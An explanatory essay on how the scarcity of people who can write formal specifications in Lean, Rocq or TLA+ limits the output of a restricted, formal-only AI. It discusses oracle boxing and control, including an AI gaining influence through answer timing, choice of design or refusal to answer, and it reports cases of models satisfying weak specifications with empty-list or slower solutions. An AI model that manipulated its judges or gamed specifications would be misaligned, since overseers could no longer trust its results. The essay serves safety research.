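# Scarcity of experts who can write formal specifications as a limit on the output of restricted AI

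## What a formal-only interface asks of its users

A formal specification states, in a language with exact rules, the conditions that a program or mathematical result must satisfy. Some proposals for safer artificial intelligence would confine a powerful system to a technical domain, such as mathematics or program design, and build it without models of human beings or of itself. Users would have to give this restricted system work through a formal-only interface, which accepts problems in a formal language such as Lean, Rocq or TLA+, but not in English. Few people write these languages well, so the system's useful output may depend less on its ability than on how fast those people can write problems for it.

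### Why leave people out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, two AI safety researchers, argued for systems without knowledge of people. They use "human model" to mean anything a system learns about what people prefer, approve of or think. For example, a program that predicts whether a person will approve a plan contains a human model.

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is the design of a city's transit network. Engineers ask a very capable system for a design, run the system in a sandbox on invented data, and get back plans that look sensible, with supporting figures and arguments. If the system knows about transit and nothing about its judges, a plan that looks good probably looks good because it is good. If the system also has a model of what its judges approve of, it could make a plan look good by appealing to them instead, which may be easier. Kumar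 and Garrabrant argue that the more information the system's output shares with the judgement people will use to check it, the less independent the check is. They compare a pupil who studies the subject with one who studies past exam papers. Both may score well, but the score is weaker evidence of the second pupil's knowledge.

They admit that leaving out human models does not remove the problem entirely. Engineers who reject bad designs and rework the system until one passes are also slowly selecting for designs that fool them. But this pressure acts only when somebody revises the system, whereas a system with a human model can optimise against its judges every time it runs.

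Kumar and Garrabrant's other argument is that a programming error could flip the sign of the system's objective. They suggest that an objective about puzzles would then be better than one about human wishes, because pursuing the opposite of what people want is much worse than pursuing the opposite of a solved puzzle. A faulty system would also need a good psychological model of people to manipulate them. These arguments rest on examples rather than experiments, and Kumar and Garrabrant say they do not intend them to be decisive.

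They are just as frank about the price. A system with human models can draw on them to work out what would be useful. Without them, someone has to turn each useful task into a well-specified one that makes no reference to people, and this must happen in Kumar and Garrabrant's words "either solely by humans or by systems that do not model humans". They find it hard to see how a machine could turn vague tasks into correct specifications without modelling humans, so for the time being most of the weight falls on people. (Autoformalization, the translation of ordinary language into formal language by machine, is the attempt to shift it.)

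Kumar and Garrabrant list systems with clear formal specifications among the approaches they would like to see more of. They do not prescribe an interface, but a formal-only one is a small step from their argument. An English request works because the listener fills in what the speaker left unsaid, which takes some model of the speaker. A formal statement means the same thing whoever wrote it, because the rules of the language fix its meaning. A formal-only interface therefore reduces what the system can learn about its users, but does not eliminate it, because even an abstract puzzle carries traces of its makers and their purposes.

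### Specifications, proofs and checkers

In mathematics, the specification is the theorem to be proved, together with the definitions it uses. For a program, it is usually a claim about every possible input. A proof is a chain of steps from axioms and definitions to the claim, each following a permitted rule. A proof checker is a program that checks these steps and accepts or rejects the proof. Checking is mechanical even if finding the proof took years, and nobody needs to trust whoever or whatever found it, so the arrangement is attractive for an AI that people have reason to distrust. A proof assistant is software in which people write statements and proofs and have a machine check them. Solver is a broader term for any system that takes a formal problem and returns a machine-checkable answer.

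Lean is a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*. Mathematicians write definitions and theorems in it, and engineers use it to prove that software behaves as it should. Lean is also a programming language, so a program and the theorem about it can be in the same file. Users build proofs with tactics, which are commands that generate pieces of proof. Lean's reference manual describes a minimal kernel that only checks finished proofs. Users have to trust only this small kernel, because it checks whatever the tactics generate. A faulty tactic can waste a user's time but cannot get a false theorem accepted.

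Thierry Coquand and Gérard Huet began Rocq, which is older than Lean, in 1984 at INRIA, the French national institute for computing research. Its users called it Coq for most of its history, and version 9.0 (2025) completed the change of name. People use it for much the same things as Lean, and also to extract programs, in languages such as OCaml or Haskell, from developments that they have proved correct. Two of its best-known results are CompCert, a verified compiler for the programming language C, and a checked proof of the four colour theorem, by which four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The Rocq Prover's *Introduction and Contents* mentions both.

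Engineers use TLA+, created by Leslie Lamport, to describe a system's design above the level of code, especially when many components act at once. In *A High-Level View of TLA+*, Lamport explains that a model has an initial condition, which gives the states where the system may start, and a next-state relation, which gives the steps it may take. The engineer then writes down a property, most often one that must hold in every state the system can reach, such as that two processes never hold the same lock. A model checker called TLC searches the model's states for a violation. TLA+ also has a proof checker, but engineers mostly use TLC. *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, by Brooker and Desai, reports that by modelling part of Amazon's Aurora database in TLA+ and a language called P, engineers found that they could cut a distributed commit from two network round trips to one and a half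 without losing safety.

### Sorting a list

Any programmer understands the request "sort this list". To put it to a proof assistant, somebody has to say what sorting is. In Lean, for lists of whole numbers from zero up, one can write:

```
def SortsCorrectly (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ input : List Nat,
    List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f input) ∧
    List.Perm (f input) input
```

The top line names a property that a function `f` may have, where `f` takes a list of numbers and returns a list of numbers. The sign `∀` means "for every", so the claim covers all lists, which testing cannot do. `List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f input)` means that each number in the output is no larger than any number after it. The sign `∧` means "and". `List.Perm (f input) input` means that the output is a rearrangement of the input, with the same numbers appearing the same number of times.

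*Week 9*, a chapter of Kevin Sullivan's online course in Lean, gives this specification in slightly different notation and then proves that insertion sort satisfies it. Insertion sort takes each number in turn and inserts it in its place in an already sorted list. The proof must show that each insertion keeps the list sorted and adds the new number without adding or losing any others. Induction then extends both facts from short lists to longer ones. The specification takes four lines and the proof several dozen. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) splits its specification into the same two conditions in Rocq.

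Now drop the second condition and keep only the demand for order:

```
def OutputOrdered (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ input : List Nat, List.Pairwise (· ≤ ·) (f input)

def alwaysEmpty (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem passes : OutputOrdered alwaysEmpty :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program `alwaysEmpty` ignores its input and returns the empty list. An empty list has no two numbers out of order, so the proof that the output is sorted is one line long. Given the list 3, 1, 2, the program still returns the empty list, yet the theorem is true and the checker correctly accepts it.

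*IronSpec*, by Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, works through the same example in another verification language and says that many newcomers make this mistake. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Another classic mis-specification*, gives a variant in which the program overwrites the array with the numbers from 1 to n. A specification that drops the other condition instead, and requires only that the output be a rearrangement of the input, also fails, because a program can satisfy it by returning the input unchanged.

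`SortsCorrectly` is a faithful specification, meaning that it expresses what its author intended, and `OutputOrdered` is not. Nothing in Lean marks the difference, since both are well-formed and both have programs that provably satisfy them. `OutputOrdered` is wrong only in relation to the request, which the checker never receives. The same point about verifiers in general appears in *claimcheck* (2026), which presents a tool for catching such mismatches. Proving the specification itself correct would require a further formal statement of what the author wanted, and the same doubt would arise about that statement. Goldweber and colleagues conclude that matching a specification to its author's intent will always be best-effort.

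Stricter proof checking does not rule out errors in the theorem statement either. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* describes a series of increasingly strict checks, the last for cases such as proofs from an "unaligned AI". In that last check, a person writes the theorem statement in a trusted environment, a tool builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, and one or more independent checkers replay the proof and confirm that it proves that exact statement. This is close to what a formal-only interface would need. It still depends, among other assumptions, on the person having made no error in the statement.

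A specification for sorting can relate the output to the input and still accept wrong results. A tutorial for another verification language, F*'s *Case Study* on quicksort, deliberately uses a weaker condition, that input and output have the same members, and points out that a program could then keep one copy of a repeated number and discard the rest. A less deliberate case appears in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), a test of how well language models write programs with proofs. One task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the output to be in order and to contain a number exactly when that number was in the input *and* occurred once in the output. If a program leaves out a number from the input, that number is not in the output and does not occur once there, so both sides of "exactly when" are false and the condition holds. The empty list would therefore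 pass, as a language model found. Repairing the specification would require stating separately that input and output have the same members and that no member of the output occurs twice.

A specification can also be right about everything it covers but omit something its users wanted. In *Vero* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can build verified software, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 satisfied all 49 specifications for a library of sorted containers when it was free to write its own code. It replaced the library's fast search, which halves the range at each step, with a scan from one end, because the scan was easier to reason about. The specifications did not cover speed, so whether they were faithful depends on whether anyone had meant to require it.

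A specification can also be too strict. If the sorting specification required the output to equal the input as well as being in order, only lists already in order could meet it, and no correct sorting program would pass. For a restricted system this error is less dangerous, since it produces a failure rather than a worthless success, but it still wastes a problem that somebody had to write. Experts make both kinds of error. Goldweber and colleagues tested the specifications of six real verified systems and found ten bugs, with at least one in every system.

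### Four skills

"Knows Lean" and "does formal methods" can each refer to several different abilities. Hillel Wayne, a specialist in formal specification, notes in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that people who say they do formal specification usually mean that they also verify things. Which of these abilities is scarce matters a good deal for a formal-only interface.

Knowing what is wanted requires no formal language. Wayne gives the example of a logging system that must satisfy the rule "all messages are logged". The rule doesn't specify whether this means all messages sent or all that arrive, whether each should be logged exactly once or at least once, or what should happen if the server fails halfway through writing one. Answering these questions requires knowing what the log is for. Even sorting requires a decision like this, such as whether two customers with the same surname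 should stay in their original order. The specification above doesn't cover this because it deals with lists of bare numbers, where swapping two equal entries changes nothing.

Writing the specification means turning the answers into a statement that has exactly those consequences. Wayne calls this a skill that people have to develop, much like programming, and the misplaced "and" in the duplicate-removal task shows how much one word can matter. For some tasks this is easy. He gives the specification of CompCert as "this will never miscompile", and thinks that recent successes in verifying code have tended to come on tasks like this, where the formal specification is so close to what people want.

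Reading someone else's specification is a separate ability from writing one, and it involves more than knowing the symbols. The two conditions on sorting have their intended meaning only if `List.Pairwise` and `List.Perm` do, and both are defined in a library that someone else wrote. When a theorem's meaning is in doubt, the Lean Language Reference advises carefully checking every definition the theorem refers to and any custom notation. The reader must also work out the least a program could do and still satisfy the specification. It seems quite possible to learn this without being able to write a specification from scratch, just as many people can judge a contract they could not have drafted. Any count of people with specification literacy should therefore distinguish between the ability to write specifications and the ability to read them.

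The field's reputation for difficulty comes from writing proofs. Wayne says this requires knowing mathematics, computer science, the problem domain, the details of the program and its specification, and the quirks of the particular prover, which he considers a specialty of its own. By his figures, Microsoft's IronFleet project took 3.7 person-years to produce 5,000 lines of verified code, or about four lines a day, and he cites this as an example of fast progress.

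With a formal-only interface, the system produces the proofs, but people still have to know what they want, write it down formally and read what others have written. Skill at proving theorems, the hardest part of a proof expert's training, would matter least. An engineer who knows exactly what a database must guarantee but cannot express it in TLA+ would need help to use the system.

Writing specifications is not entirely separate from writing proofs, though. People who write their own proofs often discover that the specification is wrong, because when a proof fails they reexamine the statement they were trying to prove. Once the system writes the proofs, its users would see only that an attempt had failed, and if the specification was too weak, like `OutputOrdered`, they would not see a failure at all.

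## The argument that scarce experts cap useful output

### A provability oracle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave an early form of the argument in a dialogue on the Arbital page *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, whose second half is still in note form. One character, Alice, wants to build an oracle, which in AI safety means an AI that only answers questions. She thinks it is obviously safer than an AI that acts in the world. The other character, Bob, replies that it would also be less useful, so she has to show how much safety the restriction adds.

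Alice responds to each of Bob's worries by adding restrictions. She seals the system in a chamber on the Moon, runs it inside three layers of simulation, tells it nothing about people and limits its answers to a few bits. Bob objects that it could learn a lot from its own code, that the timing of an answer can carry information, and that even a choice between two policies could steer the future. Alice ends with a system that only proves theorems that people chose beforehand, in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the axioms from which nearly all ordinary mathematics follows. Each proof goes to a verifier that outputs 0 or 1, and thermite then destroys the apparatus. Nobody sees the proof, so users learn only whether the system found a valid one.

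Bob agrees that this might work but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers, and says the oracle could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob accepts that some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but says his own would be ahead by "maybe a week or a month", because most of its work is in "thinking up the theorems, not proving them". He says MIRI's researchers have almost never gone more than perhaps seven days knowing exactly which theorem they wanted but not whether it was true. When Alice asks whether the oracle could suggest theorems itself, Bob refuses, because a system that picks what to prove has a rich channel for influencing the design of later AIs.

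Bob's week or month is a character's estimate for one small research group, so it carries little weight. It also concerns a different shortage from the one a formal-only interface would create. MIRI's researchers lacked clear questions, and hiring a hundred Lean experts would not have supplied any. Number theorists have a long backlog of clear questions, which is why Bob can grant that they would progress quickly. A scarcity of people who can write specifications matters most between these two cases, where many software companies fall. They have a backlog of properties they want their programs to have, which they can express in English but not in TLA+.

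More recent writers reach a similar conclusion by imagining that machines take over proof. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, a December 2024 post on the discussion site LessWrong, told AI safety theorists to prepare for AI that writes Lean proofs at a near-superhuman level. Problem-solving might then stop being the bottleneck, "instead replaced by question-posing skill". Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects the difficulty of formal verification to move to defining the specification, but he is optimistic because writing a specification is "vastly easier and quicker" than writing the proof by hand. His example of the effort that proof has required is seL4, an operating system kernel with 8,700 lines of C code. Proving it correct took 200,000 lines of proof and 20 person-years, or about half a person-day per line of code.

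If a solver wrote the proofs, the people who now write them would have far more time to write specifications. Output could therefore rise a lot even if specification became the new bottleneck. The cap is low only compared with what the solver could do if it always had problems to solve.

Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, gives another reason to expect a manageable burden. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but the theorem itself is short. Once a machine has checked the proof, a person has to understand only the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. Miranda thinks deciding what to ask may be the part that people cannot hand over, though he says he does not know. Neither he nor Kleppmann measures how long it takes to write or check a specification. Theorems with short statements are also an easier case than a hospital's software, because a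 full description of what that software must do would not fit on a page.

### Twenty uses for a proof oracle

Bob calls the oracle useless because he cannot think of theorems worth giving it. *A list of things I might do with a proof oracle*, another LessWrong post, gives 20 problems related to AI safety in reply to the claim that theorem provers would not help at all. The problems include designing an encryption scheme that quantum computers cannot break, finding the best chip for running a language model, making a chatbot that is provably "helpful, harmless and honest", and settling whether God exists.

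The post's author imagines an oracle that accepts a problem stated about as rigorously as a question in the Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. The oracle converts the problem into a formal specification, proves it, and summarises the proof in readable language. As one commenter pointed out, the input to a theorem prover is normally already formal. The list therefore cannot show that a formal-only interface would have many uses, because the author assumes the oracle does the work that makes expert time scarce.

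Other commenters thought that most of the items fell short of even the Olympiad's standard of rigour. One said that many were hard to specify as true-or-false statements, and that people had been trying for years to formalize one of them, the problem of specifying an AI that makes diamonds. Another doubted that anything short of a strongly superhuman general intelligence could formalize some of the others. The author replied that the list was not meant to be practical and estimated that only two or three items were within reach of systems built before the "singularity".

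Two of the items show how a request can look precise and still be wrong. One asks for a way to encrypt messages so that no future AI can read them. A commenter claimed to have one already, unbreakable even with infinite computing power, and the author answered that a one-time pad was not a solution. (A one-time pad combines a message with a secret random key of the same length, which both sides must share in advance and never reuse.) A one-time pad satisfies the request as worded, and only the objection revealed that the author wanted something more. The other item asks for the trading algorithm with the highest returns when run on past financial data. An algorithm with the past prices written into it would do extremely well on that test but be useless for future trading. It would meet the specification without doing the job, like the program that sorts every list by returning an empty one.

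The easiest items to state may not be the most useful. The Collatz conjecture is that, from any positive whole number, repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd numbers and adding one eventually leads to 1. It can be stated in a few lines of Lean. The list's author considers it the easiest item to formalize, but connects it to AI safety only by suggesting that a proof might lead to mathematical breakthroughs, some of which might help. A commenter preferred the chatbot as a research project, which would first require someone to define helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty.

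In 2019, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong's *Contest* offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to two kinds of oracle. A low-bandwidth oracle chooses its answer from a short list. A counterfactual oracle is rewarded only when nobody sees its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating its readers. Armstrong noted that making oracles safe in these ways meant people could no longer ask whatever they liked or clarify their terms in a long discussion.

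According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best entries for the counterfactual oracle asked it to report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Wei Dai, who won the prize for that oracle, suggested asking it to predict the best future posts on a forum for AI safety research. Such a question relies on people's own judgement, so nobody has to define good research. But an oracle needs a model of people to answer it, and a restricted system has none. The contest was small and did not involve formal languages, but its best entries avoided specifying the task by a method that would be unavailable to users of a restricted system.

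### The cap as a calculation

A simple model makes the argument easier to test. It is new here and comes from none of the works just discussed. Suppose that N people can write specifications, that each of them spends h hours a year doing so, and that each specification takes w hours. Together they write N × h / w specifications a year. A share q of these are faithful, and each faithful specification leads on average to r useful runs of the solver. This r is the reuse factor. The posing rate P, the number of faithful problems that people put to the solver in a year, is then:

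```
P = N × h × q × r / w
```

Let S be the number of faithful problems that the solver has the capacity to attempt in a year, s the share of them it solves, and v the average value of a solution. Then:

```
useful output = s × v × min(P, S)
```

Here "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. While S is below P, problems queue up and a larger solver gets through more of them. Once S is above P, the solver has attempted every problem people have given it, so more capacity does not increase output.

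In an invented example, 2,000 people each spend 500 hours a year, about a quarter of a working year, writing specifications that take 20 hours each. Four in five are faithful, and each leads to one run, so they write 50,000 specifications a year, of which 40,000 are faithful. If the solver can attempt only 10,000 faithful problems a year, it is the bottleneck, and doubling its capacity doubles the output. If it can attempt 40 million, 99.9 per cent of its capacity is idle, and the output is the same as if it could attempt 40,000.

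| Change to the invented inputs | Faithful problems a year (P) |
|---|---|
| None | 40,000 |
| Every specification is faithful (q = 1) | 50,000 |
| Twice as many people (N = 4,000) | 80,000 |
| Specifications take a tenth of the time (w = 2) | 400,000 |
| Each specification leads to 1,000 runs (r = 1,000) | 40,000,000 |

Doubling the number of experts would take years of training and would only double P. Reuse can grow much more, because a program can start another run without taking up anyone's time. A tight cap therefore requires both few experts and a low r.

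None of these inputs has been measured, and errors compound because the formula multiplies them. If N, h, w and r could each be wrong by a factor of three, P could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. The formula is more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting output.

It also understates the harm from unfaithful specifications by counting them as merely worthless. Miranda says that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof, because people will rely on it. Suppose each such result does damage c, and the solver succeeds equally often on faithful and unfaithful specifications. With the first set of inputs, people pose 40,000 faithful problems and 10,000 unfaithful ones, so the damage cancels the benefit when c is four times v. If only half the specifications were faithful, the damage would cancel the benefit when c equals v. The damage is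 probably somewhat greater than this calculation suggests, since a specification that is too weak is usually easier to satisfy than the one its author intended.

The quantity w has to include the time spent working out what to ask. In Bob's field this is nearly all of w, so a faster way of writing Lean would hardly change the result. In ordinary software, too, finding out what people want may take much of the time. *Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* (2026), an essay on formal verification, calls it a truism of software engineering that this takes far more time than anything else. Users struggle to explain a program's purpose in enough detail, and analysts go back to them with repeated revisions.

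Suppose that 12 of the 20 hours in the example go to these conversations and eight to the formal writing. A tool that made the writing ten times as fast would reduce w to 12.8 hours and raise P to 62,500, far below the 400,000 it would reach if all of w were cut tenfold.

### Fewer problems, but better ones

Even if the number of problems is fixed, a stronger solver can produce more value from them. With 40,000 problems a year and equally valuable solutions, a solver that succeeds on nine in ten produces nine times as much as one that succeeds on one in ten. The share solved cannot rise above one, but v, the value of each solution, has no similar ceiling. A stronger solver can settle questions that are worth more, and one important theorem or one verified operating system could be worth more than thousands of minor results. Once the solver has run through the queue, more capacity alone adds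 no useful output, but a stronger solver still can.

A more capable solver can also reduce the work of posing problems. To get a hard theorem proved by a weak solver, an expert has to break the argument into smaller claims, perhaps fifty, and write a formal specification for each. A strong solver can prove the theorem from a single specification. The hours per specification in the formula may stay the same or even rise, but each specification is worth much more.

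Experts can also choose to pose the most valuable problems first, in which case scarcity leaves out the least valuable ones. Suppose that the total value of P problems grows as the square root of P. Halving P then reduces the total value by about 29 per cent, and cutting P to a hundredth leaves a tenth of the value. The square root is another invented assumption, but any rule that makes later problems worth less gives a less than proportional loss. The same assumption shrinks the benefit of removing the cap. A reuse factor of 1,000 would multiply the number of problems by 1,000 but their total value by only about 32.

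This objection to the argument assumes that the people who write specifications know which problems are valuable, and often they do not. A nurse may know which failure of a drug pump would be most dangerous but not how to state its absence in Rocq, while an expert who could write the statement may never have seen a drug pump. If experts picked problems at random from everything people wanted, halving P would halve the value. Most choices would fall between random and perfectly ranked. Customers who pay for specifications would steer experts towards more valuable problems, at least when the beneficiaries have money, though each conversation between a nurse and an expert adds to w.

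What a user gets from a specification also depends on how the question is posed. A user can ask whether a particular sorting program meets its specification and get a yes or a no, or ask the solver to find a program that meets the specification and get the program. The two questions need almost the same formal statement, but in the second case the user does not have to write the program. This possibility appears in the proof-oracle list, and several of the list's items, such as the chip design, depend on it.

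*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) describes a similar division between existing tools. Computer algebra systems compute specific answers, such as the integral of a function, while people use interactive theorem provers to prove a property of something they already have. Sarma and Hay regard computer algebra systems as primitive oracles for mathematics, and they want researchers to combine the two kinds of tool so that users get a computed answer with a guarantee. They also list restricting oracles to yes-or-no answers among the proposed measures for making them safer.

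Such a restriction might not prevent users from asking for a design. A commenter on the Arbital page observes that people can extract a full solution from yes-or-no answers. Any solution that a computer can store is a string of ones and zeros. The user asks whether some solution starts with 1. If so, the user keeps the 1 and asks whether some solution starts with 11. If not, the first digit must be 0, provided that a solution exists, and the user asks about 01 next. A solution 1,000 digits long takes about 1,000 questions. An ordinary program can write all the questions from the original specification, so they take no expert time. But the 1,000 runs produce a single answer, so setting r to 1,000 and counting the full value of v for each run would be a mistake.

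The slow method is safer in one respect. A solver that returns a whole design can pick any design that satisfies the specification, and that choice is the kind of channel that worried Bob. If the user always tries 1 before 0 and gets a correct, proved answer to every question, the order of the questions fixes the result and the solver has no choice to make. However, the solver must sometimes prove that no solution starts in a certain way, which can be much harder than finding a solution. If the solver may decline to answer, it regains some influence over the result, as the same commenter warns.

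Asking a solver to find something also makes a faithful specification more important. A specification for a sorting program might require the output to be in order but omit the requirement that it contain the same items as the input. If a programmer has written a sorting program in good faith and asks the solver to check it, the omission may do no harm, because the program probably keeps the same items anyway. If the programmer asks for any program that meets the specification, one that always returns an empty list is among the easiest to find and prove. So q will probably be lower when the solver must find something than when it checks work that people have already done.

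### Specifications that already exist

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, accepts that scarce expertise has held formal methods back and that specification is a bottleneck. In *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, he replies that some tasks are already well specified, that AI systems can handle others by learning from data, and that AI tools can help people specify the rest. He sorts software tasks by how much work they leave for people.

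Drexler puts the human burden at "approximately nil" for properties that everybody wants. For example, programs should run without crashing, hanging or letting an intruder tamper with them, and a database should carry out a transaction completely or not at all. This part of his reply suits a formal-only interface very well. An expert can state once, for a given programming language, that a program never reads memory outside its own area. People can then put the same demand to the solver for every program in that language, so if there are a million programs, the specification has a reuse factor of a million.

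Some of Drexler's other examples are less convincing, because agreeing on a property is easier than stating it formally. He says that flight control software should never command an aircraft to crash, but a formal version of that rule needs a description of the aircraft, the air and the ground. He also includes compliance with privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR, and lawyers argue about what those laws require. Experts might need to do this work only once for each aircraft or law, so reuse would still be high, but some expert work would remain. Universal properties also leave out what a program is for, so the sorting program that always returns an empty list would satisfy them, since it never crashes, hangs or leaks data.

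Drexler next considers replacing existing software, where he calls the burden of specification "potentially small and informal". The old program could serve as the specification if the new one had to give the same output for every input. This would require a formal account of the programming language, but not of the program's purpose. However, the new program would also reproduce the old one's bugs. To avoid this, Drexler would rather describe behaviour that satisfies users' needs and allow moderate improvements, as in any new release. With a formal-only interface, an expert would have to specify those improvements. Without an expert, users would get only faster or safer copies of what they already have, though these could still be very valuable.

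For new functions, Drexler describes AI systems that talk with users, show them diagrams and simulated behaviour, and warn them of consequences they may have missed. People would explore options and choose among them without having to write or even understand masses of formal specifications. A restricted system cannot do this because it has no model of people. A separate AI outside the interface could, but people would then have to trust its account of what they asked for. This limits how far Drexler's reply applies to restricted AI, but it is not a mistake in the reply, since he is writing about AI in general and never proposes a formal-only interface. The strength of his reply also depends heavily on how much of the world's demand for software falls into each class, which he does not estimate.

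*Why Software Requirements Get Easier in an AI Economy* extends the idea of existing specifications to a future economy in which programs request most new programs, and many of the requesting programs already have formal specifications. Its example is a function that raises a number x to the power n. An AI agent finds that n is 13 in half of the function's uses, and a mechanical procedure produces a faster version for that case. The new function's specification can also be produced mechanically. If the original specification defines the result as x multiplied together n times, replacing n with 13 gives the new specification, and no expert has to write it. Web browsers are a more familiar case, since published standards already describe at length how a browser must display a page.

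The essay concedes that writing the specification for the whole AI ecosystem, from which the other specifications would descend, "remains at least as hard as usual". The economy of programs it describes is a forecast, and the code example shows only that the mechanism works on a small scale. A reader with experience of very large corporate projects commented that their databases held thousands of requirements, which were never fully consistent despite thorough reviews. If a new specification copies two requirements that contradict each other, no program can satisfy it.

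Reusing a specification also spreads its errors. If 1,000 problems are based on one unfaithful specification, all 1,000 results may be worthless. Reuse doesn't change the average share of good results, but it makes failures come in large groups, and errors in the most widely used specifications can do the most damage.

On the other hand, reuse gives experts time to be careful. Suppose that r is 1,000 and the solver can make only a million attempts a year. With the other inputs as before, the experts supply 50 million problems, far more than the solver can attempt, and a fifth of its attempts go to unfaithful ones. If the experts spent ten times as long on each specification and this raised the faithful share from 80 to 99 per cent, they would supply five million problems, still more than the solver could attempt, and 990,000 of its attempts would go to faithful problems instead of 800,000.

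## Counts of people who use Lean, Rocq and TLA+

Nobody keeps a register of people who can write formal specifications. Any value for N, the number of specification writers in the formula above, has to come from public data on contributions to these languages' shared libraries, forum accounts, software installs and survey responses. Each source includes people who could not write a faithful specification and misses people who could. For example, a student who once attended a Lean workshop may appear in several sources, while an engineer who writes TLA+ inside a company may appear in none.

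### Names in Mathlib's history

Mathlib is the main community library of formalized mathematics for Lean. Its contributors are the easiest Lean users to count because its change history records who wrote what. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* page showed about 300 contributors in January 2024 and 588 in a copy from June 2026. The number seems to have nearly doubled in two and a half years, but both figures are unreliable.

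In *Number of contributors to mathlib?*, Levinson (2024) asked the Lean forum about the figure of 300 Mathlib contributors because it seemed low. One member explained that nobody had updated the figure since the community moved Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which was so different that volunteers had to port about a million lines of code. Another member counted the names in the change histories and found 330 for the old library, 210 for the new one and 425 different names across the two, though a few people appeared twice under different spellings.

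The statistics page's count of 588 contributors was probably already out of date in June too. *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, talk, August 2026) gives 770 contributors and 285,000 theorems, while the page listed 220,675 theorems. The number of theorems is unlikely to have grown by 29 per cent in two months.

The growth rate depends on whether the 770 includes people who contributed only to the old library, which Rothgang doesn't specify. If it does, it should be compared with 425, and the rate is about 26 per cent a year. If it doesn't, it should be compared with 210, and the rate is about 65 per cent, but part of that growth would come from old contributors making their first change to the new library. The lower rate is the safer guide to how many new people are arriving. At that rate, the number of contributors doubles every three years.

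A total of this kind can only rise, and someone who corrected one comment in 2018 counts as much as someone who has written a whole branch of algebra. In the 2024 discussion, a member proposed a better measure, which was to rank contributors by the number of lines they added over six months and count how many people it takes to reach 95 per cent of the total. He noted that this would be unfair to people who improve the library by shortening proofs, and others suggested corrections. Nobody in the discussion calculated the result, so the 770 could include several hundred regular authors, or a few dozen and many people who made one small change.

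Being listed as a Mathlib contributor is also weaker evidence of skill than it was in 2024. Mathlib requires people to disclose their use of AI, and Rothgang lists changes that a language model generated for people who don't understand them well as one of the project's current problems. Such a change has to pass review before it enters the library, but the person who submitted it may still be unable to write a similar one alone.

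Many Lean users never contribute to Mathlib, because they work in separate projects that build on it. One of these formalized a generalization of Carleson's theorem, a hard result about when a Fourier series converges to the function it represents. According to Rothgang, its 28 contributors wrote 35,000 to 40,000 lines of Lean, and many were undergraduates or worked outside the relevant field. They had a detailed written proof to follow and Lean to check each piece, so people could help without understanding the whole proof. This suggests that there are more capable Lean users than Mathlib's history shows. It also shows that a person can contribute a good deal of proof without using the skill that matters for a formal-only interface, which is deciding what a theorem should say.

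### People who review the statements

Mathlib's reviewers are a smaller group, but their number is a better indicator of how many people can write formal specifications. Because Lean checks the proofs, reviewers can concentrate on whether the definitions are right and the statements are general enough to be useful. Rothgang lists trustworthiness first among Mathlib's values, and explains it as having definitions and statements that experts have audited. Other experts have seen the reviewers' judgement of formal statements and come to trust it.

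Rothgang counts 60 of them, about one for every 13 contributors. Of these, 28 are maintainers, the only people who can accept a change into the library. In *Growing Mathlib*, Baanen, Ballard and colleagues (2025) put the number of maintainers at around 30 and said it was growing steadily. A year later the number was about the same, although the library had continued to grow.

Baanen and colleagues also reported about 1,500 open pull requests (proposed changes not yet accepted or closed), or about 50 per maintainer. The review backlog is smaller, because an open request may be waiting for its author to fix something or for another change to go in first. The Lean community's *The mathlib review queue* (2026) lists only the requests that are ready for a reviewer. Baanen and colleagues print a sample of five requests from a list of those with no assigned reviewer, and these had spent between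 8 and 75 days in review. They add that new requests often get a quick review, so these five are probably among the slower cases.

Mathlib spreads the work of reviewing by letting anyone comment on a change. Experienced reviewers can then recommend the change to the maintainers. Baanen and colleagues say that about a third of the changes accepted in the previous year had gone through this step. They also say that most maintainers have teaching, administrative or supervisory duties, and that many contributors are volunteers or treat Mathlib as a side project. For these people, h in the formula is low as well as N. The earlier example assumed 500 hours a year, which would be a lot to ask of someone who reviews mathematics in their spare time.

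Mathlib's review queue gives some idea of what happens when formal proofs arrive faster than people can read the statements. Rothgang warns that changes written by AI could burn out reviewers and maintainers. A restricted system that proved theorems in bulk could put similar pressure on the people who had to check that the theorems were worth having. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, because Mathlib's reviewers also check names, style, and where in the library a result belongs, which someone who wants one theorem proved can ignore.

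### Forum accounts and editor installs

Wider counts of Lean users give much larger numbers. The Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops the language, keeps a dated list of milestones. The Lean community's forum on the chat service Zulip passed 5,000 members in November 2021 and 10,000 in September 2024, growing by about 28 per cent a year, close to the lower rate for Mathlib's contributors. By May 2025 lecturers had taught more than 50 university courses using Lean. By September 2025 people had installed the Lean extension for the code editor VS Code more than 100,000 times, with more than 30,000 of those installs in 2024.

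In an August 2025 forum thread called *Are there many Lean users now?*, one member noted that a job advertisement from Axiom Math, an AI company, had drawn over 1,000 applications, and asked whether Lean now had tens of thousands of users. Another member answered that the company was also hiring machine-learning engineers, who are far more common than Lean experts.

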